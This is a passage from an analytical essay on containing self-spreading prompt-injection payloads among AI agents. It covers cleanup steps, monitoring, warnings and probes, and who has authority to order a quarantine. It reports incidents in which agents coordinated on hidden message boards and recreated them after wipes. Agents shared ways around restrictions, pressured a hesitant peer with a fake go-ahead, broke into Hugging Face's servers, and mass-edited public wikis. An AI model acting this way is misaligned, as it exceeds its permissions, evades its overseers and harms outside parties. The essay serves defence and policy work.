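These findings point to a six-step release procedure. The operator rebuilds the agent from a trusted copy, deletes everything derived from the payload, stops untrusted text from getting back into trusted files, tests the agent, warns it, and watches it for a stated time. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, though there is some evidence for each step.

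To rebuild an agent, the operator first shuts it down, along with any other agent or program that can change its files. Software outside the agent's control then replaces its settings, identity file, scripts and add-on packages with copies made before the agent's first exposure. If an agent misbehaves on Friday because of a document it read on Monday, Thursday's backup already contains the payload. The operator can use the provenance graph to find the time of first exposure, but must either discard the notes the agent has made since then or check them individually.

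The second step is to delete what the agent and the agents it works with derived from the payload, including summaries, notes and messages in shared stores. Taint marks identify the candidates for deletion. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 683 papers, distinguishes between blocking a harmful action, repairing the record that caused it and repairing everything derived from that record. It finds little evidence on the last of these. PropGuard, which makes affected agents redo their work from corrected inputs, comes closest to this full repair, but only in simulated attacks.

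Deleting every tainted item would destroy a lot of harmless work. A less destructive option is to move these items to an archive that no agent can read, then recreate the important ones from clean sources. The archive also preserves evidence for investigators. Wiping a shared store once may not be enough, because agents can recreate it, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

### Keeping the payload out

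The third step prevents the payload from returning to the files the operator has just restored. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes how to do this without relying on the model's judgement. The operator seals the core files so that only an administrator can change them, through a separate, signed update. The agent's new memories go into a holding store that the software doesn't load automatically. Free-text instructions can't move from there into trusted memory, and other entries can do so only if they fit a fixed format, come from an approved source, and have limited authority and a limited lifetime.

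Any ordinary file an agent writes after reading untrusted text is also marked as tainted. The software refuses to load that file into a model that can still take risky actions, such as messaging other agents. A simple program can still check the file and return a short result, such as an error code. Only a procedure outside the model can remove the mark, since an infected model could otherwise declare its own files clean.

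The researchers prove that no payload can complete its cycle under these rules, provided the software controls every such read and every risky action. An agent with direct access to the disk would break that condition. They tried the rules on one of the three frameworks and blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but did not report failure rates or delays. The rules also limit what an agent can learn, because much useful advice doesn't fit a fixed format.

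An experiment in *Mind Viruses* shows why the seal on an agent's identity file has to work from outside the model. On a simulated social network, none of the evolved payloads spread beyond the first agent they infected. The researchers then used an installation script that overwrote the identity file of any agent that ran it, and the payload passed to a new agent in about 60% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash, but only about 5% on GPT-5.4. The model never had to decide to edit the file, so an instruction not to edit it would have made no difference.

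A milder measure is to label memory entries. Chen and colleagues describe a test called AuthMem-Bench, in which a label shows whether a remembered text has the authority to direct the agent's actions. Labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 test pairs, and agents completed about 40% of authorised tasks with or without them. The test covered a single cycle of writing, remembering and acting, so it doesn't show whether labels would keep working over many sessions.

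### Why a clean test proves little

The fourth step is to test the agent before reconnecting it. Chen and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of probes before and after an agent changes itself, to see whether it has started to use tools more freely or skip confirmations. An operator could run such probes on both a cleaned agent and a copy that was never exposed, then compare the results.

Each probe should begin with a fresh session, because that is when the software loads the identity file. Some probes should leave the agent idle with a new partner, since infected agents in *Mind Viruses* often became absorbed in leftover tasks and forgot to pass the payload on. The operator should also read the agent's files, because *Mind Viruses* found that checking what agents had written in memory gave less noisy results than questioning them or judging their behaviour.

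An agent that checks another must not read from the same memory. In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, a reviewing agent shared a memory store with the deciding agent. The reviewer never saw the first agent's proposal, but when the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 341 of 354 runs.

A single probe can miss even an active payload. Going by the table above, a probe that checks only whether the agent tries to pass the payload to a test partner would miss about 23% of infections in the identity file and 68% of those in other files. If results were independent, three probes would reduce the miss rate for the identity file to about 1%, but it would take eight to bring the rate for other files below 5%.

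Repeating a probe doesn't help detect a dormant payload, which waits for a trigger that the probe doesn't contain. Suppose an exposed agent has a 40% chance of being infected, and a probe detects an active payload 90% of the time. If all payloads are active, a clean result lowers the chance of infection to about 6%. If half are dormant, it lowers the chance only to 27%, and ten clean results in a row lower it only to 25%. If all are dormant, the chance stays at 40%.

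Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows an agent is vulnerable, but a claim that it has recovered has to cover every later situation in which leftover text might take effect. So it often makes more sense to rebuild every exposed agent than to try to clear some of them by testing. Probes are then useful mainly for catching mistakes in the rebuild.

### Warning and watching

A warning is the easiest of the six steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the default identity file telling agents that self-spreading ideas were in circulation, that a request to do something and pass it on was the sign of one, and that they should not comply. None of the four payloads that made agents act could spread among agents with this warning. Many of the warned agents persuaded the infected one to clean up its identity file.

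The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that would get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, none spread beyond the first agent. The one payload they single out as able to spread at all infected that agent about 5% of the time.

The safety rules that Zhang and colleagues tested against their worm worked much less well. One explanation is that the payloads in *Mind Viruses* survived only if they openly asked to be copied, which is what the warning describes. A payload that makes an email assistant quote a whole message in its reply might never ask to be copied. The two studies also used different models and routes of infection, so an operator should not expect a warning to stop every payload.

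If an agent or a script can overwrite the identity file that contains the warning, the payload can remove the warning, so sealing the file should come first. A strict warning might also make agents refuse legitimate notices that ask them to inform colleagues.

The last step is to watch the agent after its release. The danger is a payload that the cleaning missed and that takes effect only at the next scheduled task or when another agent opens an old file. Suppose its trigger occurs at random, once every τ days on average. The chance that the payload stays silent for T days is

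e^(−T/τ),

which falls below 5% when T is about three times τ. For a trigger that occurs once a week on average, the operator should watch for three weeks, and for a monthly one, three months. No study appears to have measured τ for real payloads. An operator could estimate it from the agent's own schedule, so that the watch includes at least one run of every regular job.

The agent can work during this time if the operator limits what it can do. In a test on one framework, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* found that the worm could persist but not spread when agents had no access to messaging. An operator could therefore return the agent's other tools first and hold its messages to other agents for checking until the watch ends. If the agent were still infected, the worm would then stay in that agent.

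Releasing a group of cleaned agents together can shorten the observation period. If the operator cleaned 20 agents in the same way and the method left the payload in all of them, the first symptoms are likely to appear about 20 times sooner than they would in a single agent. If each agent encounters the trigger about once a month, watching all 20 for four or five days gives the same confidence as watching one for three months. This doesn't hold if the payload triggers in all 20 at once, such as on a fixed date. The operator can check for a date trigger by running an isolated copy of one agent with its clock set forward.

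## Who can order a quarantine

An operator can isolate, clean and watch its own agents, but a payload that travels by email or sits on a public page soon reaches agents that belong to other people. To contain it, someone has to persuade or compel all of those people to act. Health authorities can do both when a disease spreads. Many companies and a few government agencies have power over agents, but each can reach only some of them.

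### The powers behind public health

Health authorities learn of many outbreaks because the law requires doctors and laboratories to report them. In England, a doctor who suspects a notifiable disease, such as measles or cholera, must tell the local authorities within three days, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent. The doctor doesn't wait for a test result. Laboratories separately report the dangerous organisms they identify, so officials can still learn of cases that doctors missed. Officials in different towns can also use the laboratories' tests to tell whether they are dealing with the same outbreak.

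Most people who should stay at home do so when asked, but an English local authority can ask a magistrate to order a person into isolation or quarantine. The order lasts at most 28 days unless the magistrate renews it, and the person can ask the court to change or cancel it.

Nobody has a power like this over countries. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may become an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports. It can recommend measures but not impose them. Governments agreed on the current rules in 2005, after SARS exposed the weakness of the old ones, which required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China's first SARS cases appeared in November 2002, but the government did not report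 the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003.

There is no list of notifiable exploits for AI agents, no laboratory whose findings everyone accepts, and no court procedure designed for disconnecting agents. The closest thing to a shared set of names is the CVE catalogue, which gives each known software vulnerability a number. OpenAI does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through other channels. A payload that only manipulates a model, without exploiting a bug in the surrounding software, might therefore never get a number. Vendors differ on this. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a number to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make its Copilot assistant leak data.

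### Who can cut off an agent

Reid and colleagues classify systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. If one organisation governs all of them, it can order a quarantine on its own. If several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, none can control the whole system, but their agreement can name someone who may suspend an agent. The open internet has no central authority. A single email can carry a payload from one of these settings to another.

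Operators have the most complete control, since they can switch an agent off, but many are individuals who don't monitor their agents. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every thirty minutes could keep sending a payload for weeks after its owner has lost interest.

As Chocron and colleagues note, a vendor that has found the responsible account can warn, throttle, suspend or terminate it. A vendor could also block a known payload for all its customers at once, before it reaches the model. If agents mix at random, vendors would have to block the payload for more than 76% of agents to stop an outbreak with R = 4.2, the same threshold as for tracing. Suppose three vendors serve 40%, 25% and 15% of agents, and the remaining 20% use models that their owners run themselves. If all three vendors block the payload, R falls to 0.84. The outbreak continues if the smallest vendor declines (R = 1.47), or if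 all three take part but their filters miss one copy in ten (R = 1.18). A small vendor can therefore decide whether the outbreak ends, and a vendor that acts alone may lose customers without stopping it.

Add-on marketplaces can remove malicious packages, which were the worm's most successful route in the AgentWorm tests. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, can already quarantine a suspicious project so that nobody can install it while administrators investigate. But removing a package doesn't remove the copies that agents have already installed, and it may not end the attack. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, by using stolen accounts to publish infected versions of other packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages, but a new version of the worm appeared in November.

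Messaging platforms can disable an agent's account and block messages that contain a known payload. Some email services can remove a malicious message from inboxes after delivery. A service that encrypts messages end to end can't read them, so it would have to rely on users' reports. Cloud hosts can disconnect a server without understanding what its agents are doing, but this also stops everything else on the server.

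National cyber agencies mostly give advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect equipment. It did so in December 2020, after hackers had hidden a back door in SolarWinds' network-monitoring software, but it could not give private companies the same order. Germany's national cyber agency can order large telecoms companies to redirect malware traffic. Courts can also authorise action on private machines. In 2021, a court let the FBI delete, without asking the owners first, back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in.

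| Who | What they can cut | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anything its own agents do | Other people's agents |
| Vendor | An account's access to the model, or a known payload in any customer's input | Agents on other vendors' models or on models that owners run themselves |
| Add-on marketplace | New installations of a package | Installed copies, and packages from elsewhere |
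| Messaging platform | Accounts and messages on its service | Other channels, and text it can't read |
| Cloud host | A server or its network connection | Agents on home or office computers |
| National cyber agency | Government systems, and sometimes more | Most private systems, and anything abroad |

Almost none of these bodies could reach an agent that runs on its owner's computer with a downloaded model, uses packages from a private website and sends email from its own server. The owner could still switch it off. Otherwise, someone would have to get the owner's internet provider to cut the connection or obtain a court order in the right country. Nobody appears to have counted such agents.

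### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The closest real case to an outbreak between organisations involved no attacker's payload. It began in May 2026, when agents that OpenAI was training and testing started to exchange messages against the rules. Some of them later broke into another company's systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first known note for other agents on 12 May. Other agents found such notes and replied, and a shared message board formed inside a service that OpenAI ran for its researchers. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and getting some forbidden access to the internet. The staff who led the security response in July did not know that the board existed or how much the messages mattered.

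On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the service fail. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. Zhan and colleagues say a new board appeared within two days of the wipe, while OpenAI's timeline dates both the completed rebuild and the new board to 8 July.

The staff's wipe failed because it removed the messages but not the agents' reasons for writing them, much as cleaning a reservoir of infection doesn't make the hosts less susceptible. The agents were trying to solve a set of 898 security puzzles, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board. Newly started agents ran on the same model and met the same obstacles, so they looked for help in the same way.

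About 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers from 11 July and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that found the agents. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and announced its role on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

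Agents adopted goals from each other, as they would from a self-replicating payload. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if someone in charge had approved it. Other agents read the board, concluded that the activity was wrong, and left.

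Agents with the same training and the same puzzles may have reached similar plans independently, though, so the 58% is not an adoption probability. Wu and colleagues say the reported facts don't establish a complete causal chain of contagion. Outsiders have also had limited access to the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) rests on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI, which reviewed the report for redactions.

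OpenAI was both the operator and the vendor, and it also ran the service that housed the board. It could have stopped the agents at any time, but the people with the power to do so did not have the information. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring software to these tests, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would have been fast enough in July, but the fast payload in the earlier example would infect 40,000 agents before the 30 minutes were up.

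In a separate case that month, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models from OpenAI and another laboratory when some agents went beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute, as operator, detected this on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI, the vendor, until 3 August. OpenAI's model had also used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left publicly exposed. Neither company could have traced that contact from its own records alone.

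### Thousands of posts on a quiet wiki

During the same months, other OpenAI agents used DSEWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had to answer research questions within a time limit, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. No attacker's payload was involved here either.

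According to Willison's (2026) summary in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, agents began posting links on DSEWiki on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June, they noticed the deletions and started backing up pages.

A platform can delete the pages that agents write, but only whoever runs the agents can stop them from writing more. For several days, the wiki's moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). The posts almost stopped on 22 June, one day after visitors from 13 OpenAI internet addresses viewed the site. The researchers who reconstructed the episode infer that OpenAI noticed and intervened. The moderator needed about five weeks to repair the wiki.

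The public learned about this from outsiders. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd and others found the posts while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Counts range from more than 15,000 edits to about 18,000 posts. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, NDTV's syndicated copy of a 4 September Reuters report, cites people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Four people also told Reuters that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

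OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" the next day but, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, did not say what it had known or when. The company later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

Other site owners then checked their own records, and on 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation also found failed attempts to break into a note-taking tool, and traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. An earlier warning from OpenAI might have prompted this search months sooner.

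### Coordinating without the power to command

The internet has had outbreaks that no single authority could control, and people improvised. On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a worm that infected about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet then. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed it and circulated fixes within days. They had no common contact point, and many sites had disconnected from the network that carried the advice. A friend of Morris anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late to help much.

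Weeks later, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It took reports at any hour, worked out which ones described the same problem, connected experts with each other, and published advice. It could not order anyone to disconnect a computer or fix a program. It later gained some leverage by publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after a report, whether or not the maker had fixed them. A similar centre for agents could confirm that a text is a payload and distribute its signature. It would need a channel that the payload doesn't use and that stays open when operators cut their agents off.

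Twenty years after the Morris worm, the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers. Each day the infected machines computed a list of 250 domain names and tried to fetch new instructions from them. The attackers needed to register only one of those names to take control. Researchers worked out the method and could predict the lists, so Microsoft, security firms, universities and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names first. The group pointed some of the names to its own servers, which recorded the infected machines that connected.

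In March 2009, the authors released a version that produced 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 countries' domains. Within weeks, the group had persuaded registries around the world to help. This largely kept the authors from using the domain names to control the infected machines, but the new version also let machines pass updates directly to each other, and some machines received new software that way in April. Millions of machines stayed infected because the group could not clean them without their owners.

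Conficker depended on domain names controlled by a limited number of registries, which agreed to cooperate. A few large vendors and marketplaces have similar control over many agents. But the group responding to Conficker could see each day's names in advance and had weeks to prepare for the larger lists. A fast-spreading payload would leave vendors only minutes, so they would have to agree beforehand on who may declare an outbreak and what each of them will then block.

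### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that reports an infection bears most of the cost, while the benefit goes mainly to others. Let H be the harm that an early warning would prevent across all operators, s the share of that harm that would fall on the company itself, and L what it loses by reporting. A company that considers only its own interests reports if

s × H > L,

but a warning is worthwhile for everyone together whenever H > L. Suppose a warning would prevent $10 million of harm and the company would suffer 1% of it. Reporting saves the company $100,000. If it expects to lose $500,000 in business, it stays silent, even though the warning is worth twenty times what it costs.

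Lawsuits can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Bot Mutiny mentions one that a nonprofit has brought against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Governments can be discouraged from reporting diseases in a similar way. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and other countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa.

Companies can also avoid reporting an event by putting it in another category. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki posts as a matter for alignment research. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package store RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also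 reported incidents months after they happened.

Regulators can lower L as well as punish operators who fail to report. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually does not penalize them. Operators who report infected agents could get similar protection, perhaps on condition that they hand over the payload.

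### What companies have to report

Several rules already cover parts of an outbreak.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Any organisation that controls personal data | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Larger organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and cloud computing | A significant security incident | 24 hours |
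| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are using, or a severe incident | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

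These rules might not cover a self-replicating payload. If it copied itself without stealing data, the GDPR might not apply. California's definition centres on death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers, so a payload that only disrupted 10,000 email assistants probably wouldn't count. The rules also don't clearly require the maker of an agent to treat a persuasive text as a vulnerability in its product.

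The reporting deadlines are also too long to keep up with the spread. If each generation takes two minutes, a payload could go through 720 generations within even a 24-hour deadline. Reports on this timescale can help investigators and later victims, but they come too late to guide a quarantine while a fast payload is spreading.

In September, OpenAI added a voluntary scheme, described in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within twelve, but sets no timetable for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that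 the Hugging Face case would have fallen into that last group. The cases most likely to affect other companies therefore have no deadline.

OpenAI says that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI has signed the EU code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The two positions are partly compatible because the code covers serious harm, which would not clearly include agents writing on a quiet wiki. OpenAI's own framework covers models that depart from their instructions or safety rules. An agent that obeys a stranger's payload might fit that description, or OpenAI might treat it as an ordinary security matter.

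Public databases can't fill these gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies press articles about AI, as in its *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The monitor can list an outbreak only after a journalist has written about it.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents, with deep access to the developer's evidence. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

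### The case for a central body, and the case against

A central body could connect reports that no single company can. Hugging Face had the traces of an attack on 16 July, while OpenAI had the agents' logs. If both had been required to report to the same office, the search for a source might have started with every company running security tests, rather than with an accident of timing at OpenAI. A central body could also check that a supposed payload is real before thousands of operators act on it, and compel vendors that would otherwise refuse to cooperate. In the three-vendor example, whether the outbreak ended depended on the vendor serving 15% of agents.

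The strongest objection is that a power to block text is easy to abuse. Some payloads in the *Mind Viruses* experiments spread only a belief, and a government could describe a political message that people's agents pass on in much the same way. Searching every agent's inputs for a banned text would also show who had read it. Health officials have less room for such abuse, because a laboratory test for measles doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

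Mistakes would also spread further. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because so many organisations used software that installed the firm's updates automatically. A mistaken quarantine order could stop agents on the same scale, and an attacker who could forge orders could stop them without a payload.

A single body can also fail when people need it most. The central controller in AIRLOCK fell behind with only 63 agents. A single body's funding can run out too. In April 2025, the US government's contract for running the CVE catalogue was within a day of expiring when CISA extended it.

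Requiring several bodies to approve an order would reduce some of these risks. Suppose any three of five independent organisations can together order vendors to block a payload. If each organisation wrongly approves 1% of requests, and their errors are independent, at least three would approve the same bad request about once in 100,000 times. If each answers in time 90% of the time, at least three would do so in 99% of cases, making the group more dependable than a single body. In practice, the organisations would often see the same evidence and make the same mistake.

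Orders could also expire by default, as an English magistrate's order does after 28 days. For agents, an hour might be enough. Vendors could hold messages that contain the suspected payload, and the hold would lapse unless the organisations examined the text and renewed it. An operator whose agents were stopped by mistake would lose an hour's work and could appeal. The orders would still need a legal basis in each country where vendors operate, and agents on their owners' computers would comply only if the owners had installed software that enforced the orders.
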